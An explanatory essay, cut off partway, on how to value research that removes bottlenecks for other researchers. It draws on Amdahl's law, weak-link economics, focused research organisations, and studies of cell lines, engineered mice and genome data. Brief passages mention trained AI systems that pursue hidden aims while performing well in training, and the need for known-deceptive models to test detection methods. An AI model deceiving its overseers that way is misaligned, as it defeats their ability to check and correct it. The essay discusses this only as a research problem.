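# Research that unblocks other researchers, and how to judge whether speeding it up is worthwhile

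## What unblocking research is and why its value is a matter of time

Unblocking research is work that people value mainly because it removes an obstacle for other researchers on an existing agenda. It often produces something modest, such as a measuring instrument, a dataset, a working baseline that later experiments can improve on, or a definition precise enough to prove theorems about. Few people outside the field want these things for their own sake, but some funders build whole institutions to supply them. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025) describes one attempt, the nonprofit Convergent Research, which Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded in 2021. It sets up small, start-up-like organisations, each meant to remove one particular obstacle in science.

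Judging whether such work is worthwhile is hard because someone else would eventually do much of it. If another group would have published the same dataset a year from now, publishing it today gives the field the data one year sooner, which can be worth a great deal or almost nothing.

### A laboratory that waits for a microscope

Suppose a cell biology laboratory wants to film how a protein moves inside living cells. Existing microscopes damage the cells within seconds, so the biologists cannot start. Another laboratory is building a gentler microscope and will have it working in two years. Three engineers offer to build a serviceable version in eight months if someone funds them.

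The missing microscope is a bottleneck, a missing input or unfinished step that limits how fast an agenda advances. The filming and everything later built on the films are downstream research, the work that uses the unblocking result. How much of this work to credit to the engineers depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if this person or team had not done the work. Here, the biologists would have started filming in month 24. Month 24 is therefore the baseline date, when the result, or a good substitute, would otherwise have arrived. The time gained is the interval between the actual date and the baseline date, here sixteen months.

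The words "or a good substitute" matter. If a manufacturer is about to release a cruder device in month 14 that is good enough for most of the filming, then the engineers have gained six months for that filming, not sixteen.

The baseline date is also uncertain, because the other laboratory may fail. Suppose it has a three-in-four chance of finishing in month 24, and that if it gives up, the next attempt succeeds in month 60. The average baseline date is then month 33, and the expected time gained rises from sixteen months to twenty-five. Allowing for the other laboratory's failure therefore adds nine months, more than a third of the engineers' expected contribution.

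### AI alignment, and Christiano's answer

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. The problem arises because developers train a modern AI system on data and feedback, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and find out afterwards what it does. The field is broad. A talk by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, covered topics ranging from inferring what people prefer to verifying the properties of advanced systems. *AI Risk Intro 2*, an introduction for newcomers, describes alignment as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on what their subject is or how to approach it, and warns that a failure at the first attempt might be fatal.

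Both features matter for unblocking research. The biologists can all name the microscope they lack, but alignment researchers may disagree about which step is missing, so any claim to have found a bottleneck is open to dispute. And if a first failure could be fatal, even a good result that comes too late is useless.

Christiano has put the case for thinking about safety research in terms of time more plainly than most. After a PhD in learning theory, he did alignment research at OpenAI, eventually ran its language model alignment team, and by 2021 was working at the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session on the AI Alignment Forum (Christiano, 2021), one participant asked him for the best examples of progress in AI safety research that had reduced existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. The participant wanted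 to know whether more technical work helps directly, or is mostly irrelevant or of only second-order use.

Christiano answered that the line between direct and second-order effects is hard to draw. He wrote that developers would not deploy the algorithms of the time directly, and that someone would likely have developed any effective one later anyway. In his view, the main use of such an algorithm is to speed up the development of later algorithms and give researchers practice at making the relevant kind of progress.

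He then approached the question through a thought experiment in which a huge amount of computing power suddenly becomes available and pushes machine learning to risky levels at once. He asked which techniques the laboratories that train the largest models would use. He expected them to train on human feedback with the best evaluations they could find, and thought their familiarity with the method would help. He gave moderate credit to the discussion of debate and iterated amplification, two proposals for using AI systems to help people judge AI outputs. He thought experience with adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, would affect how carefully the laboratories did it at scale. Broad arguments about risk and deception would make people more likely to notice warning signs. He saw a modest chance that interpretability, the study of the inner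 workings of trained networks, would detect a serious problem in time. The make-up of the alignment teams and the governance of the laboratories would probably matter a good deal too, though he found these harder to trace to safety research.

Christiano was unsure that the exercise helps anyone set priorities, since he thought most work has mostly indirect effects. But it does show why getting a result earlier can matter even when the result is bound to come. If the imagined windfall of computing power arrived without warning, researchers could use only the techniques they already had, and a method found two years later would come too late to help.

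The answer is one experienced researcher's judgement. He was working through some eighty questions in a day or two, and he wrote under another of them that "all of my thoughts are half-baked". He offered no data on how often other people later produce the same algorithm, or how much later they do so. His answer states the hypothesis well, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

### Final solutions, training and new agendas

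People easily mix up unblocking research with three other kinds of contribution, and each of them calls for a different sort of estimate.

Unblocking research is easiest to distinguish from research that solves the final problem. A vaccine protects the people who receive it, while the laboratory test that let researchers compare candidate vaccines helps people only once another team uses it. An alignment example of unblocking research is an algorithm that the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* presents as one of the most valuable results of the center's approach. The algorithm estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple type of neural network, over random inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The usual method, Monte Carlo estimation, is to run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs. The center's algorithm instead works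 from the network's weights. Its error, averaged over possible settings of the weights, stays within a chosen limit ε, and it takes less computation than sampling.

A method for finding the average output of a small network on random noise is valuable for the research it lets others do next, since nobody urgently needs the output itself. The center could ask one academic to extend the method to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and another to think about Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer, each starting from the class of functions they know best. Any of this work the academics take up would be downstream research as defined above.

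In 2021, Christiano said he wanted the center's initial projects to produce an algorithm that worked well in practice and that AI laboratories could adopt immediately. Success would have contributed to solving the final problem. Even if adoption proved hard, he thought alignment researchers would be better off with a proposal they all felt good about advocating. One project can therefore aim both to contribute to the final problem and to help other researchers, and someone assessing it has to say which of these the argument for funding it rests on.

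Recruiting and training researchers produces people whose skills stay useful after a competitor publishes. Once the other laboratory finishes its microscope, the engineers' version no longer gives anyone a head start, but the engineers still know how to build microscopes. The "practice" in Christiano's answer is this kind of benefit. In the same session, he advised newcomers to implement machine-learning algorithms, run experiments and do academic research in any vaguely relevant area, which are mostly exercises whose results no other researcher is waiting for. A project that saves no time may still be good training, but then it has to be compared with other ways of training people, and a fellowship may train them better.

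Opening a research agenda is harder to separate from unblocking, because the work might otherwise have started decades later or never. Christiano thought the world would be significantly worse placed to work on alignment if people never recognised it as a distinct problem and lumped it in with vague concerns about safety. When researchers first marked out the subject, there was hardly a community working on it, so they were not removing an obstacle that held others up.

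He also gave a borderline case when asked for the most important thing alignment researchers had learned in ten years. He picked the argument that training may produce a system that is "trying" to do something, and that such a system can perform well in training regardless of what it is trying to do. Because people now look for this, he expected them to notice it earlier than they would by experiment alone, and he added that at the extreme they might have missed it entirely. Whether more of the argument's value comes from noticing the problem sooner or from noticing it at all depends on how likely the extreme case is, which he did not estimate.

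The boundary also depends on how the work is described. Christiano named more theoretical work on neural network verification (proving that a network meets some requirement on every possible input) as an area that looked rather empty, but he warned that it could look reasonably crowded if the subject were divided differently. Describing a project narrowly enough can make it seem irreplaceable, because no one else is doing exactly that work. It is safer to describe the project by what downstream researchers need, since any substitute that meets that need counts towards the baseline date.

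### Why the clearest needs may be the least rewarding

It may seem paradoxical that the more clearly a field needs a result, the more likely someone else is to supply it. Christiano's wording implies this, since the algorithms others would have developed later are the effective ones, and developing an ineffective one sooner saves no one time.

If fifty laboratories want the microscope, a rival version will probably follow two months after the engineers' own, because several of those laboratories can build instruments and manufacturers can see a market. The engineers will have saved fifty laboratories two months each, or 100 laboratory-months of waiting. If only three laboratories want the microscope, but nobody else would have built one for another three years, the engineers will have saved 108 laboratory-months. Removing the obscure bottleneck therefore saves about as much waiting as removing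 the obvious one, although a visitor to the field would have heard only about the latter.

Research that others need can still go undone, because someone must have both the means and a reason to do it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, holds that overcoming a bottleneck can set off a cascade of follow-on research, but that the work often goes undone. Academic careers do not reward large cross-disciplinary teams or projects with a low chance of publishable results, and companies cannot profit from public goods. In *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues similarly argue that academia, venture capitalists and government laboratories do not take on mid-scale projects of this kind.

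Convergent Research's *About us* page goes further and describes public goods "that would not be produced any other way", whereas Christiano presumes that others would have got there. The organisation has secured almost $400 million for such projects, so it has every reason to think them irreplaceable. Taken literally, its claim is too strong, because a gap that has stayed open for ten years may still close in the eleventh. But replaceability, the degree to which others would have done the same work, does seem to vary a great deal with the kind of work. Others are much more likely to have developed an algorithm that one or two people can try out on existing computers than to have built infrastructure that needs twenty engineers for five years and earns none of them a professorship.

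Publicity also changes the estimate, because the better known a gap becomes, the sooner a funder is likely to pay for filling it. Convergent Research's *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*, for example, is a public database that links gaps in research and development to the tools, technologies or data that might fill them, and to existing initiatives. A funder can use it to check who is already working on a gap, but it also brings the gap to other funders' attention.

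The time gained can even be negative. One participant asked Christiano to imagine that, a hundred years later, his research had clearly turned out to be bad for the long-term future, and to explain what had happened. He said the most plausible explanation was that he had crowded out people who would have done a better job. He might also have claimed ideas that others would have developed further, leaving them less credit to win. In the microscope example, this would happen if the other laboratory heard about the engineers and abandoned a superior design in month 10, so that the field got a really good microscope later than it otherwise would have.

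### The four questions

Whether a piece of unblocking research is worth doing turns on four questions.

- How much is held up? A long list of people who would like the result is weak evidence, because some of them have other things to get on with. If the biologists need eight months to grow their cells anyway, a microscope that arrives next week sits in its crate.
- When would others have done it? The answer is a spread of dates with some chance of "never", and it has to allow for substitutes and for what other teams do once they hear that someone has started.
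- What is the time gained worth? This depends heavily on whether there is a deadline, a date after which further progress on the agenda no longer helps. In alignment the usual candidate is the arrival of the AI systems that the research was meant to make safe.
- What else does the work speed up? Other people will use a good tool for purposes of their own. In alignment the worry is the capability side effect, the degree to which safety research also makes AI systems more powerful, useful or profitable, and the case people argue about most is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward learned from human judgements of its outputs.

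## How a bottleneck holds back a field, and why it can persist

The missing piece that a field waits for may be a machine, a file or a single precise sentence. The common kinds of bottleneck, with an example of each, are:

- An instrument. Tracing the wiring of a brain is so expensive that neuroscientists can do it only on a small scale. Marblestone and Gamick describe an imaging system, under construction at an organisation called E11 Bio, that is meant to cut the cost a hundredfold.
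- Software. Mathematicians had no convenient way to let a computer check a long proof line by line. Lean, a language for writing proofs, now gives them one.
- Data. Anyone who wants to predict a drug's side effects needs to know which proteins the drug acts on. In FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview by the Federation of American Scientists, Adam Marblestone lists the largest map of such interactions among the early products of the organisations he helped to launch.
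- Access. The data may exist where researchers cannot get at them. *Research Ventures Catalyst finalist applications February 2025* (2025), a British government page, describes a plan to bring decades of hospital and biobank records on cancer onto one secure platform.
- Computing power. A university group may have a sound idea for studying how a large AI model picks up some behaviour, and no money to train the model several times over.
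- A definition or formal statement. In the 1920s mathematicians asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given statement of logic is provable. Nobody could show that there is no such procedure until Alonzo Church and Alan Turing said, in 1936, exactly what counts as one.
- A test case. People who design methods for catching deceptive AI models need a model that they know to be deceptive. Without it they cannot tell a method that works from one that doesn't.
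- A demonstration that an approach is practical. A government is unlikely to pay for mapping a whole mammalian brain until someone has mapped a piece of one at a tolerable price.

One result can remove several bottlenecks at once. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gave researchers in deep learning both data to train on and a common test.

### What a faster step does for the whole project

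When a laboratory gets a tool ten times as fast as its old one, only the steps that use the tool speed up, so the whole project still takes more than a tenth of the time it did before. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this point in 1967 about computers that divide a calculation among many processors. Some of the calculation has to run in sequence, which limits the gain. The formula now called Amdahl's law applies to any work whose steps follow one another.

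Call the project's present duration 1, and let p be the share of it that goes to the blocked step. A tool makes that step s times as fast. The rest of the project still takes 1 − p and the improved step takes p/s, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If the blocked step takes 40 per cent of the time (p = 0.4) and the tool speeds it up tenfold (s = 10), the new duration is 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the old one. The project runs 1.56 times as fast, so twenty months of work take just under thirteen. A perfect tool, which did the step instantly, would still leave 0.6 of the old duration, so no tool can speed up the project more than 1.67-fold. A crude tool that only doubled the speed of the step would make the project 1.25 times as fast and save half as much time as the perfect tool.

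The same tool helps some users far more than others. Marblestone and Gamick report that the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, which works on proteomics (the large-scale measurement of proteins), found ways to run nearly thirty times as many samples in parallel. If this cut the wait for samples thirtyfold, a biologist who spends half of each project waiting would work almost twice as fast, while one who spends a tenth of it waiting would work 11 per cent faster.

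Amdahl's law can also understate a tool's value, because people usually estimate p from the projects they run now. Marblestone and Gamick note that the cost of sequencing a million base pairs of DNA fell from over $5,000 to less than a penny in two decades. One use that followed is identifying species from samples of air and water. At the old price, hardly anyone would have tried this on a large scale, so there was no slow project to speed up. When work is wholly blocked, its old duration is in effect infinite, so the formula can't be used to compare it with the new one.

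### Steps that run side by side

Amdahl's law applies when steps happen one after another. When several teams work at once, the finishing date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each can't start until the one before it is done.

Suppose an experiment needs a new tool and a new dataset. One team needs twelve months to build the tool, another needs nine months to collect the data, and the experiment itself takes six. The experiment cannot start until the tool is ready, so the project takes eighteen months. The dataset has three months of slack, which is how late it could arrive without delaying the project.

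Suppose that the engineers find a way to build the tool in six months. The data still arrive in month 9, so the experiment ends in month 15. A saving of six months on the tool has shortened the project by three, because the dataset is now the limit. Other changes to the same project give other results:

| Change | Tool | Dataset | Experiment | Whole project | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
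| None | 12 | 9 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Halve the tool's time | 6 | 9 | 6 | 15 | 3 |
| Halve the dataset's time | 12 | 4.5 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Halve both | 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Halve the experiment's time | 12 | 9 | 3 | 15 | 3 |

Halving the dataset's time saves nothing by itself, but it saves three months once someone has halved the tool's time. A funder who considered the dataset alone would decline to speed it up, and would be right unless another funder was already paying for the faster tool. Cutting three months from the experiment saves all three, because every path to the result includes it. The greater a field's serial depth (the number and length of steps that must follow one another), the more of the time saved on any step comes off the total.

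Uncertainty about when the dataset will be ready reduces the gain further. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that it will take fifteen months instead of nine. The faster tool saves nothing in that case, so the expected saving falls from three months to two.

### Weak links

Economists know this pattern from factories and whole economies, where they speak of complementary inputs, meaning inputs that are worth little without each other. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took his title from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In his model a product requires n tasks. A worker's skill q is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average, so a q of 0.95 could mean a 95 per cent chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5 per cent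 chance of ruining the product. Expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB,

where k is capital, α fixes how much capital contributes, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when nobody makes a mistake. The part that matters here is the product of the q's. A study with four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.5 keeps 41 per cent of its full value. Raising the weak step to 0.6 brings the figure to 49 per cent, while making one of the strong steps perfect brings it only to 43.

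Kremer's formula also implies that improving one task is worth more when the other tasks go well. A new microscope does more for biologists who can already grow their cells and analyse their films than for those who can do neither, so the field with the most problems is not always the best place for a new tool.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary draft, use a more general formula. If Yᵢ is the output of task i, total output is

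Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, which makes every task essential. Even if every task but one had infinite output, total output would only equal the output of the remaining task.

With σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to 1 divided by the sum of the 1/Yᵢ. Inputs of 10, 10 and 2 give an output of 1.43. Doubling one of the inputs of 10 raises output by 8 per cent, while doubling the input of 2 raises it by 56 per cent, to 2.22. Doubling the weak input therefore raises output more than increasing both strong inputs without limit, which would bring it only to 2.

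This case is Amdahl's law again. If Yᵢ is the speed at which a project gets through a step, the step takes time 1/Yᵢ, and the times add up. As σ falls towards zero, output approaches the smallest input, much as the experiment above had to wait for the slower of the tool and the dataset.

How much weak links limit the whole depends on the elasticity σ, and estimates for an economy may not apply to a laboratory. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post critical of Jones, gives his elasticity as 0.2. At that value, doubling one of the tens would add less than 0.1 per cent.

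In their draft, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks they had automated by 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. By this estimate, most of the growth came from using machines for tasks that people had done by hand, rather than from better machines for tasks already automated. If research is similar, a crude first tool for a step that has none may be worth more than another refinement of a good one. But this is an analogy, and the estimate is rough because Jones and Tonetti identified the automated tasks by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research, a measurement they call "heroic".

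Bayesian Investor also objects that Jones takes the set of necessary tasks as fixed. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing a task, as when a tractor replaces an ox, but the task of tilling the soil remains. Researchers can sometimes drop the task altogether. Biologists who cannot film a protein in living cells may infer its movements from thousands of still images of dead cells. When researchers can easily work around a missing tool, a weak-link formula overstates how much its absence holds back the field.

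### Why nobody fills a gap that everyone can see

A field's weakest link may persist even when strengthening it would help the most. One reason is that the benefit is spread over many users. Imagine a tool that costs $30 million to build and would save each of 300 laboratories $200,000. The total saving is twice the cost, but no single laboratory would pay more than $200,000 towards it. A typical project gets roughly that much from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main American funder of basic research, according to *NSF experiments with new kind of science funding*, an IEEE Spectrum article. A company could build and sell the tool, but to recover its money it would probably have to keep the design or the data closed, so fewer people could build on them.

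Academic and commercial incentives are another obstacle, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Rodriques and Marblestone (2020), in *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, attribute the academic part of the problem to a system that rewards individual credit. UIDP (2025), which connects universities and industry, likewise observes that conventional funding often rewards publications and incremental advances but does little for open tool-building.

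A bottleneck can also persist because removing it is a large job. Convergent Research's *About Focused Research Organizations* says it is hard for a university laboratory to hire many engineers at industry wages or to do a lot of work that nobody can publish. According to Watney, in *Using X-Labs to Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, most federal science funding in the United States goes through mechanisms designed for individual investigators. Few of those investigators have run a project of this kind. Marblestone told IEEE Spectrum that academics often do not know at first how they would manage $50 million and a professional engineering team.

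A whole field may know about a gap without anyone writing a proposal to fill it. Marblestone and Gamick found that, without a credible offer of money, it often makes no sense for scientists to spend time sketching a project of this size, because they have experiments to run and papers to write.

Most of these explanations come from people who advocate a new kind of funding. They are plausible and consistent with each other, but a gap can also stay open because filling it is too hard or not worth the money. The fact that a gap has lasted for years does not show which reason applies.

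### Focused research organisations

Focused research organisations are the best-developed attempt to fill such gaps. They are small, temporary, start-up-like non-profits that Convergent Research sets up, and they let other researchers use what they build. Rodriques and Marblestone proposed in 2020 that the American government set up sixteen of them over five to seven years each, with $25–75 million for each one, about ten times a typical academic grant. The first ones that Convergent Research launched are somewhat smaller. Marblestone and Gamick looked for projects that 10 to 30 full-time employees could finish in three to seven years for $20–50 million. Each organisation has to plan from the start who will host its tool afterwards, whether a foundation, a government or a company.

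Convergent Research looks for bottlenecks by interviewing scientists, holding workshops and paying fellows to write white papers. It estimates that one workshop and paper cost about $60,000. It also runs open calls, including one with the British government's Advanced Research + Invention Agency that drew nearly 100 applications and sent five founding teams to a six-month residency. The staff then reject projects that an existing institution could do, such as those from scientists who want more money for their laboratory's usual work or founders who want charitable funding for an ordinary start-up.

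Among the remaining ideas, Marblestone and Gamick prefer those near the "trunk" of what strategy games call a tech tree, a diagram of which inventions depend on which. They picked out Lean early, on a hunch that mathematics underlies much other work, and Lean has since become important for AI systems that prove theorems. There is also an economic reason for this preference. In Jones's earlier working paper, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a gain in goods that firms use to make other goods multiplies along the chain, and a tool for making tools should work the same way. Based on early work, Marblestone and Gamick estimate that perhaps 100 to 200 foundational gaps suit their model.

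For anyone planning something similar, the most useful part of Marblestone and Gamick's account is what went wrong, including trouble with milestones. Convergent Research describes the organisations as pursuing quantitative goals that they set in advance and do not change. After four years, Marblestone and Gamick write that good milestones are hard to forecast years ahead. They now combine a fixed overall aim with near-term goals that a team revises several times a year and decision points at which it may abandon the project.

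Management was hard too. Some founders struggled to make expensive decisions quickly or to release something before it felt perfect, and Convergent Research now recommends executive coaches and experienced operational staff. Raising more money midway was harder than raising it at the start. A working prototype did not attract users by itself, so each team had to find them. Sam Rodriques adds in the FAS interview that founders too often neglect to publish or talk to funders, and so miss feedback that would improve the work. Recruitment had worried many people beforehand but was manageable, though technology companies still outbid the teams for some senior posts.

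These are the founders' judgements of their own model, and they raise money for it. The successes that Marblestone lists, such as a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of proteomics, mostly describe what the tools can do, not how much they sped up anyone's research. Rodriques himself calls the model "still an experiment".

Independent assessment has barely begun. The British government pays half of the £25.8 million for Bind Research, the country's first focused research organisation, through a pilot programme called the Research Ventures Catalyst. It has also commissioned an outside evaluation of the programme, under a £504,300 contract due to end in June 2032 (Contracts Finder, 2025). In the United States, the NSF announced in 2026 that it would put $1.5 billion over ten years into X-Labs, which are independent research teams organised in a similar way. An expert in the IEEE Spectrum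 article says there is no great evidence comparing how different funding mechanisms perform, and hopes X-Labs will supply some. The article also reports that specialists in the study of science disagree. Some doubt that governments can apply one successful agency's methods to everything, and others think the national laboratories already do this kind of work.

The loudest criticism of X-Labs is that they would take money from other research. Physics World's *National Science Foundation’s X-Labs initiative draws fire as ‘terrible idea’* reports that the money could come from cutting the budgets of existing NSF directorates by up to 30 per cent. Neal Lane, a former director of the NSF, called the plan terrible for that reason, though the critics as a group did not object to the concept. Jenn Gustetic of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that has proposed more public support for independent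 research organisations, told IEEE Spectrum that X-Labs would complement the existing system rather than displace it. The article puts their annual cost at less than 2 per cent of the agency's budget. Either way, a new tool-building organisation should be compared with the research that the same money would otherwise have paid for.

### False bottlenecks

Sometimes researchers identify a bottleneck, someone removes it, and their work goes no faster. The models above offer several possible reasons. The step may have taken only a small share of the time, or it may have had slack. Another obstacle may have come right after it, or people may already have had an adequate workaround.

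*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of a bottleneck. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Researchers who spend most of their time on those decisions would gain little from a faster computer.

Surveys of what scientists need can point to false bottlenecks, which seem to hold a field back but whose removal changes nothing. Scientists lose nothing by asking for an instrument. A missing instrument is also easy to name and nobody's fault, whereas few people will tell a funder that a vague hypothesis is holding them up. People who build a tool that changes nothing have little reason to write about it, so false bottlenecks are probably more common than published examples suggest.

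A funder can test for a bottleneck before paying for the whole tool. The cheapest check is to ask several laboratories how they spent the last two years, month by month, and work out p, the share of time taken by the blocked step. Records of past projects are better evidence than opinions. If the blocked step took 5 per cent of the time, even a perfect tool would make those projects only about 5 per cent faster, and the case for funding it would have to rest on new projects it would make possible.

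For those, the funder can ask what each laboratory would do in the first month after the tool arrived, and what it has already set aside for using it. Convergent Research spends much of its proposal review on exactly how researchers would use the output. Cells in the incubator and a student assigned to the work are better evidence that a group is waiting for the tool than a letter of support. The funder can also look for clumsy substitutes, because people who are badly stuck usually try something, such as borrowing time on a distant machine or doing by hand what software ought to do. If nobody in the field has tried a substitute, the need may be mild.

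Another test is to compare laboratories that already have the tool, or something close to it, with those that do not. If the laboratories with the tool do not get through the work faster, the tool is probably not the limit. If they do, the tool still may not be the reason, because laboratories that can afford it probably also have better staff and more money.

The most direct test is to remove the block for one or two groups by some expensive means that would never work for a whole field. A funder could send the biologists to film their cells for two weeks at the only laboratory with a suitable prototype microscope. This would cost some train tickets and two weeks of machine time. If the biologists publish within months, the microscope was the obstacle. If the films sit on a disk for half a year because nobody has time to analyse them, the field needs image-analysis software first.

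## What happened when tools, materials and data became available

A trial with one or two laboratories shows a funder how those laboratories would use a new tool, but not how a whole field would use it over ten years. The best evidence on that comes from natural experiments, in which an accident or administrative decision changes researchers' access to one input but not to a similar one.

The accident matters because people tend to make the best inputs available first. Curators collect the cell lines that scientists ask for, and programmers write software for methods that are already catching on. If research using those inputs then grows faster than research using others, the better access may have caused the growth, or the inputs may have been better to begin with. Economists call the second possibility selection, and the credibility of each study below depends on how well it accounts for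 it.

### Cell lines that moved to a public collection

Biologists who want to build on a published experiment often need the living cells it used. They can ask the author for them, but the author may be slow, unwilling to help a rival, or unaware that the stored cells no longer match their label. Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators found that HeLa, a vigorous cell line, had contaminated dozens of other lines widely used in the 1970s, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research.

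Biological resource centres also make materials available. They check what each sample is, keep it alive and send it to any scientist on standard terms. The largest, the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Virginia, holds more than a million materials. One of its early deposits was a heat-loving microbe from the hot springs of Yellowstone. Nobody at the time saw a practical use for it. More than fifteen years after the microbe's discovery, Kary Mullis used it to develop the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA, and won a Nobel Prize.

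A story like this can't show how much the collection contributes in general. In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2010) looked for materials that had moved to ATCC for reasons unrelated to demand. They found three collections of cells. The Salk Institute gave up one under funding pressure, and Sloan-Kettering, a cancer centre, gave up another for similar reasons. The third moved when its keeper, Adi Gazdar, left the National Cancer Institute for a university post in Texas.

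Scientists had described materials from these collections in 108 articles. Furman and Stern paired each article with a control, usually the most similar article in the same journal and year, and compared how citations to the two groups changed up to 2001. Suppose an article on a transferred cell line drew four citations a year before the move and six afterwards, while its control fell from four to three as it aged. Without the move, the first article would presumably have fallen to three as well, so the move doubled its citations. Furman and Stern made this comparison for all the articles at once, using a statistical model that adjusts for the calendar year, each article's age and its usual level of citations.

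By these estimates, the move raised citations by between 57 and 135 per cent. The main comparison gives 125 per cent, but the estimate fell to 68 per cent when Furman and Stern allowed articles on transferred materials to follow their own time trend. The lower figure is probably safer, since articles about useful cells may be cited for longer wherever the cells are kept.

The timing supports a real effect, since citations showed no clear upward trend in the nine years before the move. Afterwards the gain grew from about 40 per cent in the first years to over 125 per cent after ten. Selection also had a large effect. In one specification, the articles on transferred materials drew 112 per cent more citations than their controls even apart from the effect of the move, so comparing the two groups only after the move would have greatly overstated ATCC's effect.

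All these cells had been publicly available before they moved, but getting them was awkward. Once access became easy, use of the cells rose by more than half, so a bottleneck can hold back research without blocking it completely. ATCC also removed doubt about whether the cells were the right ones, and the pattern of new citations fits this. Citations from articles that spanned several subjects rose by more than 150 per cent, while those from single-subject articles fell slightly. The number of institutions citing an article for the first time almost doubled.

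The gain was also largest for articles that had received a moderate number of citations before the move, so a funder who rescued only the most famous cell lines would have missed much of the benefit.

The study has several weaknesses. ATCC's catalogue names one article for each material, so some biologists may have begun to cite that article in place of another on the same cells. Furman and Stern found that citations to closely related articles by the same authors rose as well, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule out that biologists abandoned cells developed by other people. The sample is also narrow. Gazdar's collection contributed only six articles, and two of the collections moved at nearly the same time, in the early 1980s, so the estimate includes the effect of anything else that made those two more popular in those years.

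Furman and Stern also make a rough estimate of the cost per citation. They assume that adding a material to a collection costs $10,000, the top of the range in one survey, and that a funder paying for new research spends about $2,900 per citation. An article from a biology department outside the American top ten draws about 14 citations in its first five years. A boost of 68 per cent would add almost ten, at roughly $1,000 each. For the articles in their sample, each extra citation costs about $250. On these numbers, a citation gained by adding a material to a collection costs a third to a tenth as much as one gained by funding new research, or even less.

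The lower figure assumes that the cells behind an ordinary article would benefit as much as those in three specialised collections that two leading institutes and a senior scientist had thought worth keeping. That seems generous. The calculation also gives every citation the same value, whether it is to a new finding or an old cell line.

### Mice that became cheap to use

Researchers got easier access to genetically engineered mice because DuPont relaxed its licensing terms. The company controlled patents on Cre-lox, which lets researchers switch off a gene in chosen tissues, and on the technology that produced Onco mice, which are prone to cancer. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics had to secure costly licences and report to DuPont every year on their progress. After DuPont signed agreements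 in 1998 and 1999 with the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, academics instead filled out a one-page form and paid a small fee.

The change applied to academic work. NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement*, its notice of the second deal, describes terms for research that NIH conducts or supports, and leaves DuPont free to earn money from commercial applications.

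Scientists who create a new mouse strain usually publish an article describing it, and later users cite that article. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked 2,171 strains to articles published between 1987 and 1998. It compared citations to articles on Cre-lox and Onco mice with citations to articles on knock-out mice, before and after the agreements. Researchers make knock-out mice by a more common method, which the agreements did not cover.

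The study mainly examined what kind of research the mice were used for. Laboratories that have already paid for access can keep using the same strain for the same sort of study, but a high fee discourages others from trying an odd idea that will probably fail. If that is right, cheaper access should bring in new people and new topics, and it did. Most of the additional citations came from researchers who had not cited the strain before, often at institutions that were also new to it.

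Murray and colleagues measured new topics by counting the keywords attached to each citing article that nobody had previously associated with that mouse. New keywords normally become rarer as a strain ages, because later studies return to the same topics. They continued to decline for knock-out mice but increased after 1999 for Cre-lox and Onco mice.

A 2008 draft of the mouse study, cited by Williams (2010) in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated that citations rose by 20 to 40 per cent. That is well below the estimates for the transferred cell lines, but the changes in access were too different for the comparison to mean much.

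The comparison assumes that research with the two groups of mice would have followed the same course if DuPont had changed nothing. It may not have. NIH negotiated over technologies that its researchers wanted, so the timing was less accidental than Gazdar's change of job. Cre-lox also allowed experiments that simple knock-outs did not, so interest in it might have widened anyway. A separate limitation is that a new keyword shows that someone has used a mouse in a different subject, but not whether that was a good idea.

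Funders looking for bottlenecks would have missed most of this benefit if they had relied on records of how existing users spent their time, because the people who gained the most were not yet users. The agreements also did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, which they might have done if people had been making the mice mainly for the licence income.

### Genes that were private for two years

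The human genome gives the best evidence on delay, because the restriction on using some of the data was temporary and everyone knew roughly when it would end. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories posted each stretch of DNA online within 24 hours of reading it. Celera, a private company led by Craig Venter, began its own effort in 1999 and stopped in 2001 with an incomplete draft, which included some genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. By 2003 the public project had sequenced all of those genes, and anyone could use the data for free.

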